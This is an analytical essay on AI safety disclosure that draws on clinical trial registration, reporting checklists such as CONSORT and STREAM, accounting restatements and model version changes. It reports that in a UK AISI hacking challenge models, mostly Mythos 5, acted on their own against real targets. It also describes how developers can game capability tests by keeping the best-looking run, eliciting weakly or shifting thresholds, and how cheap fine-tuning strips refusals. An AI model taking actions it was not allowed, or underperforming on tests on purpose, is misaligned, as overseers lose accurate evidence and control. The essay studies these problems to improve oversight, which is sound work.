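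Registration could explain the drop if the earlier researchers had been choosing their primary outcomes after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), depending on how many of the 12 overlap with the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the rate before 2000.

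Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry sponsors usually push results towards success, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss: ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

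The trials' primary outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Drugs usually shift intermediate measures more easily than they prevent deaths. But this change can't fully explain the drop in successful trials, because among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier trials succeeded and only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

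Registration began at about the same date for every trial in the study, so nobody can separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and do not claim that registration caused the drop.

Dechartres and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing trials of the same treatment. Those not registered in advance gave odds ratios about 19% more favourable to the treatment than those that were, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% more favourable to 2% less, so the difference could be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found significant results in 53% of registered acupuncture trials and 56% of unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* found that psychologists who registered their studies reported positive results as often as those who did not. Registration probably reduces exaggeration,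 but by much less than the heart trials suggest.

### Counting the trials that never reported

Registration is more dependable at showing outsiders what is missing. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be legally required to report results had none on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Outsiders can also count the missing results themselves. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

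The law lets the FDA fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, but as of April it had never collected a penalty, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The agency sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021 to a company that had dropped the cancer drug, and the company then posted its results. The most recent letters went to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

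Even a weakly enforced duty to post trial results seems to help. For one class of diabetes drugs, sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials under the legal duty (89%) and for 177 of the other 687 (26%), according to figures in *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Part of the gap may reflect who runs the trials, since industry sponsors post results more often than others do. The duty is also easy to evade. Some researchers have left a finished trial marked "ongoing" so that the deadline never arrives, according to *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*.

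A 29.6% rate of missing results is poor, but the FDA could calculate it only because it had a list of trials to compare with the results. No one outside the developers could calculate the same rate for tests of frontier models, because outsiders have no list of the tests the developers ran.

### An entry for a dangerous-capability test

Entries in a registry of AI tests could follow the format of clinical trial entries but would need different fields. The table shows an invented entry for a test of whether a model can give expert advice on laboratory problems, and describes what a developer could do if a field were missing.

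| Field | Invented entry | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final version, with refusal training removed | Test a weaker or better-guarded version |
| Tasks | 100 multiple-choice questions, all scored | Drop the questions the model answered best |
| Elicitation budget | Four engineers for two weeks, with web search | Stop improving the instructions while the score still looks safe |
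| Runs | One full run, reported even if it crashes | Repeat the test until a low score appears |
| Threshold | Below 60% is strong evidence that the ability is absent | See a score of 63% and decide that the line was 65% |
| Decision | At 60% or above, no release without stricter filters | Call the result one factor among many |

The threshold follows an example report that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in which science undergraduates score 60% on the same questions. Researchers have proposed most of the other fields for related purposes. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research. Auditors fix the task, model, tools, budget and stopping rule before the run, and they count every audit they start, including those that never finish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds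 the lowest failure rate that the test should be able to detect. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a clean result is informative.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep a list of frontier models with their size, architecture, training data and computing power. Officials would then know which models exist, and a registry of tests could build on the list, but a list of models alone would not stop a developer from discarding an inconvenient test.

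### Hiding the opposite result

Drug companies are tempted to hide trials that found nothing, whereas AI developers are tempted to hide tests that found a dangerous ability. A developer that wants a reassuring result can dishonestly repeat a test and report only the best-looking run, or it can run one weak test. Registration works much better against selective reporting than against weak tests.

Suppose a model tested at full strength would answer 65% of a test's questions correctly on average. On one set of 100 questions, it would score below a 60% threshold by luck about one time in eight. A developer that tried five fresh sets and reported only the lowest score would get a result below the threshold nearly half the time. If the developer had to register a single run in advance and report the result, the chance would again be about one in eight.

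Suppose the developer registers its one run honestly but puts so little effort into elicitation that the model averages 55%. The model will fall below the line about 82% of the time, even though the developer has followed its registered plan exactly.

A registry can still help against weak testing if each entry includes the elicitation budget, because outsiders can then spot a weak test before the result and object while the developer has time to change it. Writing a plan down may also improve it. *Preregistration in practice* found that registered psychology studies had larger samples than unregistered ones and more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed. This is only suggestive, because careful researchers may be more likely to register. A regulator could go further and reject any entry with too small a budget, much as the FDA required diabetes drug trials to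 be large enough to detect extra heart attacks.

### Rehearsals and secret tests

Trial registration also relies on companies being unable to rehearse easily. A large drug trial takes years and costs millions, so the sponsor registers it without knowing how it will turn out. An AI developer can often run a test on a model in an afternoon, see that the result is reassuring, register the test, and run it again for the record. Requiring registration before training finishes would prevent rehearsal on the final model, but developers could still test partly trained versions and make a good guess about how the final one will perform.

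Drug trials are hard to run in secret because patients, nurses and a hospital's ethics board know about them. When a developer tests its own model on its own computers, only its employees know about the test, and the only record is in its logs. An inspector with access to the logs could compare the tests started with the tests registered. Or an independent body could hold the questions and run the test itself, so it would know about every run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends independently held questions for another reason, that models may have trained on published ones.

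Registration would at least make concealment harder to excuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments could enforce limits on dangerous research, argues that requiring scientists to register their plans makes it harder for them to claim that a violation was an accident. A developer whose employee revealed an unregistered test would likewise find it harder to claim that it had left the test out by accident.

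Regulators could also copy the journals and refuse to accept an unregistered test as evidence of safety. This would work well for reassuring results, which developers want to cite, but it would not bring out alarming results that they would rather hide. For that, the law would have to require developers to register every dangerous-capability test, and inspectors would need a way to find unregistered ones.

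### Who has tried registering AI tests

Hardly any AI safety evaluations are registered in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study did register its own plan, which counted two setups as equivalent if their scores differed by no more than two percentage points, and it reported where it had departed from that plan. The Hong trial of novices in a laboratory also registered its main endpoint, so readers can tell that its more encouraging pooled estimate came from an analysis chosen later.

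Others have argued for wider preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for it in behavioral experiments where AI agents take the place of people. These experiments cost little, so a researcher can run many versions and keep the best one. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, suggests a shared database but warns that it would need many researchers to take part and could draw attention to hazardous work.

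Developers privately set some of their test criteria in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' assessments as checking for capabilities specified in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, while Anthropic prints a threshold for each test in its system card. Anthropic's practice is more useful to outsiders, but a reader who first sees the threshold next to the score must trust the company that the threshold came first. The paper suggests that developers publicly register the evidence that would make them raise their estimate of the risk, without committing to act on it. A developer that already has thresholds could do this by publishing them a few weeks earlier. No government appears to run a registry of dangerous-capability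 tests.

### CONSORT and the patients who drop out

Reporting checklists are easier to introduce because a developer can apply one to tests it has already run. The best-known is CONSORT, which medical researchers and journal editors drew up for randomized trials in 1996 and expanded in 2001. It includes how the researchers chose the number of patients and assigned them to groups, and who was blinded.

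CONSORT also includes a diagram that follows patients through the trial. If researchers assigned 100 people to a drug and analysed 80, the diagram has to show where the other 20 went. Like an accountant's reconciliation, this exposes omissions, such as leaving out patients who quit because the drug made them ill. Kaplan and Irvin found such a diagram in 5 of the 30 heart trials published before 2000 and in 14 of the 25 published later. In the years between, leading journals began requiring authors to follow CONSORT, which its designers had no power to do.

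### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

STREAM is the closest equivalent for dangerous-capability tests. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, where a model answers a fixed set of questions. The three lead authors each wrote a draft based on a colleague's earlier checklist, then merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. They also had five people grade two real reports using a late draft, to find and clarify wording that graders interpreted differently.

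The result has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test relates to, and which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent
- how many questions the test has, who wrote them and how the answers were graded
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its ability
- the scores, their margin of error and the number of runs
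- how people did on the same test, or some other comparison
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long it had to consider the results before release

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The threshold criterion relates to registration because a report earns the full point only if it states whether the developer set the threshold before or after running the test.

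Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model. The table shows how many criteria each report met at least partly.

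| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, including 8 that at least one report met fully. A developer could therefore improve its report a good deal by copying its rivals. For example, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores for versions of that test but no confidence intervals.

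No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample test question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

The scores have limits. The developers wrote all three reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' reports may well have been worse. Grading took judgment, although two analysts graded most of the tests separately and the companies' safety teams could dispute the results. The reports are also old for this field, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

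### Newer standards and the problem of uptake

STREAM's first version does not fully cover uplift trials, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* fills part of the gap with 33 guidelines for trials in which people use AI. Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for a series by an international network of government AI institutes. It recommends that nearly all evaluations include confidence intervals. For example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. The paper also recommends that evaluators disclose their ties to the developer, and it predicts that report templates will become more common, citing one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

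None of this has the backing that journals gave CONSORT. People from frontier companies commented on STREAM, but developers decide for themselves whether to follow it, and SB 53 does not prescribe a checklist for reporting individual tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that forms filled in by hand have also had little uptake in AI generally.

One system tries to avoid depending on adoption by collecting published results automatically and flagging what is missing. No field is compulsory. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, mostly for general abilities such as mathematics and coding. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these details and the outsiders 16.6%. For 98.2%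 of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second figure to compare it with.

An automatic system can collect only what someone has published. The broader framework behind *Evaluation Cards* includes publicly registering the methods, thresholds and decision rules before an evaluation is run, but this happens outside the cards, in separate registration systems, which frontier developers have not yet used.

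### A complete report of a poor test

The main objection to checklists is that a developer can run a useless test, describe it perfectly and score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and they say that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe.

Supporters of complete reporting reply that it lets outsiders find the flaws. The o3 report is a good example. On a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no more capable. But OpenAI had disclosed that the models only had to pick one correct answer from a list. The test's makers, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first version had probably been too easy to tell the models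 apart. Readers could not have suspected this if OpenAI had reported only the two 59% scores.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a competent reader who can act on what they find in the report. In the o3 case, outsiders also needed access to both models and a better test. Even then, the correction came after OpenAI had released the model, as it usually will when a developer publishes its report on release day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that no reform of method removes a developer's conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim. They could do that from a registry entry before the test began.

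## Reports on models that keep changing

A registry entry for a test has to name the model version, because the result applies to the version tested. Most readers want to know about the version in use today, which may be different within weeks of the test. Other disclosure regimes report on things that change more slowly, or in ways that accountants and regulators have learned to handle.

A company's accounts for 2025 and 2026 describe the same legal entity, so readers can compare them even if the company has new products and managers. An approved drug hardly changes. Every tablet contains the same molecule, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement before making an important change to the recipe, so the results of a ten-year-old trial still apply to the pill on sale.

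Emissions totals are harder to compare across years because companies buy and sell factories. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, including 20,000 from one factory. It sells the factory and emits 90,000 tonnes in 2025. Its emissions seem to have fallen by 10%, but the buyer now reports the factory's share. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company chooses a base year and recalculates that year's emissions after a sale like this. If the base year is 2020, the recalculated total is 80,000 tonnes, so the rest of the business is emitting 12.5% more than before.

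A developer may train a frontier model further, give it tools, let it reason for longer, change the filters around it or replace it, sometimes without changing its name. This is partly why Carpenter and Ezell thought an AI regulator would struggle to define the product.

### What each change can falsify

A safety report contains several kinds of claim, and a given change usually threatens only some of them.

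| Change | A claim it can make false |
|---|---|
| Further training | The model refuses to help with weapons |
| New tools, or more time to reason | The model can't complete this task |
| A filter added, removed or narrowed | Safeguards would block most dangerous answers |
| Replacement under the same name | Almost any claim about ability or behavior |
| Use inside the company | People reach the model only through monitored products |

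Further training can cheaply undo a model's good behavior. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and it began to follow harmful instructions. Even harmless training data weakened its refusals somewhat. Readers would have learned little about the retrained model from refusal rates measured before the extra training.

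Tools and reasoning time mostly affect claims about what a model can't do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small limits in a test can add up. If nine settings each let the tester see 95% of a model's ability, the tester sees 63% overall, and at 90% each, 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that this multiplication treats the settings as independent, though they aren't. After release, the same arithmetic works in reverse as users turn on the settings that the testers left off.

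Changing a model's filters doesn't change its abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Fable 5 has broader filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A test of one model's biological knowledge is therefore good evidence about the other's, but a test of whether the filters can be bypassed has to be run on each model.

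The change outsiders find hardest to see is the replacement of one version of a model with another. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which had the same product name, and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

### Three or four leaders per report

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what models can do. It found that the median time a model held the top position was about seven weeks, so a report that comes out every six months spans three or four leaders.

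Some claims can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. For each danger, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed the absolute risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices, and the marginal risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from everyone else's. The marginal risk can fall when a rival releases a more dangerous model and rise when rivals tighten their safeguards, so it is even more important to date an estimate of marginal risk than one of absolute risk.

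Academic papers show what happens when readers don't get this information. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of each test. In the median paper, the models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch's index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. The conclusions in more than half the abstracts were nevertheless about "AI" in general.

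The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave a test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. The median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, but authors who record their dates may also use newer models. The evidence that papers leave out details is firmer. Among the full papers on reasoning models, about one in five said whether the reasoning was switched on.

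Developers test their own newest models, so their safety reports aren't out of date in this way when they're published. But someone who reads a system card six months later is in much the same position as a reader of one of these papers, and needs the date, version and settings to work out what still applies.

### When a new report is due

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require a report. This lets the criteria change as the technology does, but it also lets the company that would have to write the report decide when one is due.

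Under the EU Code's main test, a developer has to update its Model Report if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer has to finish the update before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

Developers can skip the six-month update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed and accepted. Roughly, this requires that the developer foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, that the model score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and that the developer know of nothing else about the model or its safeguards that materially raises the risk. Developers also need not bring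 in outside evaluators for such a model.

A developer could let a released model reason for ten times as long before answering. Because the weights are the same, the company could reasonably say under SB 53 that it hasn't modified the model. Its framework could still count the change as a substantial modification, but the law doesn't require this. The EU Code handles this better because it lists extra computing at the time of use among the changes that can require an update.

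Suppose a developer removes a filter that blocked dangerous biology questions. The model is the same, and its benchmark scores won't change, since testers usually measure dangerous abilities with the filters off. Read narrowly, SB 53 would not require a new report. But the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so leaving the old report online as if it still applied might violate it. Under the EU Code, the model would no longer count as similarly safe, because safeguards are part of the comparison.

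Merging is the most awkward case. With almost no computing, a developer can average the weights of two related models, perhaps one that it trained further on chemistry and another that it trained to work for hours without supervision. A developer's framework might measure modifications by the amount of extra training, in which case the merged model would not count as substantially modified. The EU Code has no such loophole for the developer itself, but someone still has to choose which parent to compare the merged model with, and to foresee that the combination could do something neither parent could. The European Commission's guidelines do use computing as the measure when an outside company modifies someone else's model. That company generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which a merge never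 would.

A series of small changes can escape either rule if each version is compared with the one before it. Ten updates that each improve a model by 4% make it 48% better (1.04^10 = 1.48), although no single update looks substantial. The FDA tells device manufacturers to compare a change with the last version it cleared, not the last version they sold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly promises a separate analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Legislators could easily copy this approach, although Anthropic still decides what counts as significant.

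### From one model to the whole company

Rules about modified models assume that each report covers one model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published on February 10, 2026, did cover only one, Claude Opus 4.6. The company's risk report from the same month reused much of the argument but, in the company's words, covered "Anthropic's activities as a whole".

One large advantage of reporting on more than a single release is that the report can include models the company keeps internal. In July Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5, the strongest model available to outsiders, scored 50.3%. The August risk report still covered Model 2, even though it had not gone through all the pre-release tests, according to The Next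 Web.

Anthropic's policy still leaves it some discretion. A report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Such models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

A company-wide report also makes it harder to see which evidence belongs to which model. The February report's table of biology results has a column for Claude Opus 4.6. The column includes an uplift of 2.53 times from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, but they used Claude Opus 4, which was nine months older. One of the virology scores in the column belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than Opus 4.6. Notes in the table disclose both substitutions.

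Anthropic did not repeat the trial because it already applies its stricter safeguards to every model as capable as Opus 4, and it saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 would help an attacker, which readers need to know to judge what would happen if the safeguards failed.

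### Events after the coverage date

The August report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of July 15, which the company calls the coverage date. It came out on August 14, 30 days later, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Several important things happened between those dates.

When something happens after the year ends but before a company publishes its accounts, accountants change the year-end figures only if the event reveals something that was already true at year-end. If a customer who owed the company money on December 31 goes bankrupt in January, the customer was probably already in trouble, so the company reduces the December figure for that debt. If a warehouse burns down in January, the December figures were right at the time, so the company leaves them alone but describes the fire in a note.

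Most of what happened to Anthropic that summer was like the bankruptcy. Anthropic began searching for break-ins only on July 23, but the earliest one it found that month dated from April, according to a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published. Between July 25 and 28, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access deliberately allowed and safeguards off. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The tests came after the coverage date, but Mythos 5 was already in use by that date and presumably had the same tendencies.

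Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public disclosures to July 30 and August 4, so the company could have published its planned misalignment rating and explained that these events fell outside the period. Instead, it raised the rating to "low" even though it had not yet reviewed the British transcripts, and an accountant would have agreed with that decision. The release of Claude Opus 5 in late July was more like the fire. The model was not out on July 15, so its risks belong in a note or a separate analysis.

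Anthropic's policy allows a report to include information from after its coverage date but does not require that information to be complete, whereas a listed company must look for relevant events up to the day it issues its accounts. Developers could adopt the stricter rule with little extra work. It suits AI unusually well because a stored model does not change between the coverage date and publication, so whatever testers learn about it in that period was generally already true on the coverage date.

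Later events can also support the original figures. Auditors often check whether customers paid their debts after the end of the year, because payment is good evidence that the debts were real. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. It still accepted the conclusion, because by then it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and nobody had reported the model automating research in any key field.

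### Comparing August with February

Company accounts show last year's figures beside this year's. When a company changes an accounting method, it usually has to recalculate the earlier figures by the new method so that readers can compare the years.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons between the two risk reports. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) says the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. According to The Next Web, the August report concludes that the company's models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. That suggests the models might have met the old threshold, but a reader can't tell whether they would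 have.

The new wording may well be better. Thezvi finds it a reasonable main scenario but worries about attackers who take other routes. He also expects developers in general to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Readers could judge whether a change was an improvement if the first report after it gave the result under both wordings.

Unlike accountants, who cannot rerun a past year, developers can keep an old model and put it through this year's tests. If a new test gives Model 2 a worrying score, Opus 4.6's score on the same test would show how much of the concern is new. This is like recalculating a base year in climate disclosure, and it takes only some computing and staff time.

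Anthropic's verbal scale makes comparison harder still. In an assessment published between the two reports, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than" before. It had to add the comparison because "very low" covers such a wide range. Readers can't tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means that the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

### The correction of February's rating

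In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". By then, the gap in the filters on the contractors' platforms was already nine months old. In August, Anthropic retroactively changed the February rating to "low". It explained, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

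Accounting rules distinguish errors from revised estimates. If a company expected a machine to last ten years and now expects eight, it changes its figures from now on and leaves the old accounts alone, because the old estimate was reasonable at the time. If the company never owned the machine, the old accounts were wrong and it has to correct them, which accountants call a restatement. The gap in the filters was an error in this sense, because the filters were off in February and Anthropic could have known it. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later found no clearly worrying misuse, but that doesn't make the February rating right.

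The filters had been off until April, but readers did not learn until mid-August that the February rating was wrong. A listed company that decides investors should no longer rely on its old accounts has four business days to tell them. Anthropic's policy has no similar deadline. It promises an update between scheduled reports only when a new model is significantly more capable or more dangerous, and it requires the next report to discuss any departures from the safeguards described in the last one. Neither rule would have required Anthropic to correct an old rating quickly.

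A financial restatement also often lowers the share price and may lead investors to sue, and since 2023 listed US companies have had to take back bonuses that executives earned on the wrong figures. Copying these penalties for AI safety reports now would probably be a mistake. Anthropic found this error itself and wasn't obliged to look for it, and The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Heavy penalties for corrections would give other developers another reason not to look for errors. A duty to publish a correction within a fixed number of days, with penalties only for withholding a known error, would keep most of the benefit.

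A corrected report should also leave the original where people can find it. Otherwise a critic of the original seems to be attacking claims that are no longer there. When a company amends an SEC filing, both versions stay on record. METR found that the February report had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace a junior researcher. It expected Anthropic to update the public version, so it published one review of the original and another of the expected update, and told readers to rely on the review of the original.

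### Approving changes in advance

The FDA faced a small version of this problem with medical software that uses AI. A manufacturer normally has to return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is too slow for software that improves whenever someone retrains it. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without returning to the agency.

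The FDA expects such a plan to list the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks. For example, a plan for a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans not used to train it. If it finds fewer, the manufacturer keeps selling the old version or applies for permission to sell the new one.

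A frontier developer could use a system card to describe planned changes to a model and the tests they must pass. For example, it might say that it expects to raise the reasoning limit by up to four times, but will first rerun its biology and hacking tests at the new limit and hold the change back if any score is more than three points above the published one. As with a registered test, readers could object to the pass mark in advance. The EU's AI Act already has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, but not for general-purpose models.

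The plan for brain scans works because the program does one job, doctors can establish the right answers, and the score can fall if the program gets worse. Dangerous abilities are harder to test this way. Opus 4.6 already beat the human baseline on all four tasks in one set of biology tests, and by August the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, with models scoring so close to the top that further progress hardly showed. A saturated test gives the same result before and after a dangerous improvement, so any change would pass. The benchmark requirement in the EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule has the same flaw.

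The FDA can reject a weak change control plan, while an AI developer would be approving its own. But such plans are worth borrowing for changes to filters, tools and reasoning limits, as long as test scores can still rise or fall. They would not be enough for a new model, because the developer can't list its abilities in advance.

### Findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general solution. It notes that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so it recommends that each finding list the assumptions it depends on, called validity conditions, and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. It also recommends combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major events and continuous automated checks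 on things that change fast, such as the settings of a live model.

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) already sets out conditions under which its conclusions would also cover a later model, and Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Under the EU Code, developers should describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and update the Model Report if one of them occurs. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office, so the public may never see these conditions or learn that one has occurred.

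The wording of a condition can decide whether a finding stands. Suppose the February rating for chemical and biological weapons had depended on the filters running on Anthropic's public products. That condition would have held throughout, because it left out the contractors' platforms, which nobody had thought of. If the condition had instead required the filters to run on all traffic from people outside the company, checked by an automatic count, the finding would have failed on the day of publication. A developer that wants its findings to last will prefer the narrower wording, or something vague such as "no material change in safeguards", so an outside reviewer should have a say in the conditions.

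Findings with many conditions won't last long. If a finding depends on ten independent conditions and each has a 2% chance of failing in any month, the chance that the finding still holds after six months is 0.98^60, or about 30%. A single overall rating for a company would be invalid most of the time, and readers would learn to ignore notices that it had lapsed. Separate findings for each danger, with a few conditions each, would be more useful, because the failure of a biology filter would not affect the finding on sabotage.

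When a developer withdraws a finding, readers know to stop relying on it, but the developer doesn't have to do anything else. Developers could attach a response to each condition, such as cutting off the contractors' access until the filters are back. Anthropic has shown it can act quickly once it knows about a problem. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

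## Findings that are dangerous to publish

If Anthropic had found the contractors' route early and described it in a public report before closing it, other people could have used it. Financial, climate and clinical disclosures seldom carry this risk. For example, publishing a drug's side effects doesn't help anyone make them worse.

### Hazardous, secret, private or embarrassing

Information is hazardous if publishing it would help someone cause the harm the report is about. For example, a prompt that gets a model to answer questions about weapons is hazardous because anyone who reads it can use it.

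Developers also keep facts private for reasons other than danger. Publishing a trade secret, such as a method of cleaning training data, would help competitors. Publishing personal data, such as a user's conversation in an incident report, would expose the user. Publishing an embarrassing fact, such as a filter that nobody switched on, would hurt the developer's reputation. Developers have good reasons to leave out hazardous details and personal data, and a fair case for leaving out many trade secrets. But embarrassing facts belong in the report, because fear of embarrassment helps make developers careful.

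A fact can change category or belong to two at once. While the filters on the contractors' platforms were off, that fact was hazardous, because any contractor who learned of the gap could have used it. Once Anthropic closed the gap, the fact was merely embarrassing. A faster training method is a trade secret, but in a report about AI progress running out of control it is arguably hazardous too, because publishing it would speed up every developer.

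Danger is also a matter of degree. Suppose publishing a detail raises the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which may be more than the detail is worth to readers. If publication also led other companies to fix the same weakness, lowering the chance by two in a million, publishing would be the safer choice. Nobody can measure either change in probability, so the decision depends heavily on who estimates them.

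### What companies may leave out of their filings

Securities regulators start by assuming that investors are better off with more information, and most of their exceptions protect companies from competitors. For instance, a company that files an important contract with the SEC can black out a supplier's prices without asking permission, but only if the prices aren't material and the company normally keeps them private. It also has to mark the gap. Material terms have to stay in, even if disclosing them helps competitors.

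The 2023 rule on reporting cyberattacks lets a company withhold technical details that would interfere with its response, and delay its report if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Investors lose little from these exceptions because they mainly want to know how much the attack will cost.

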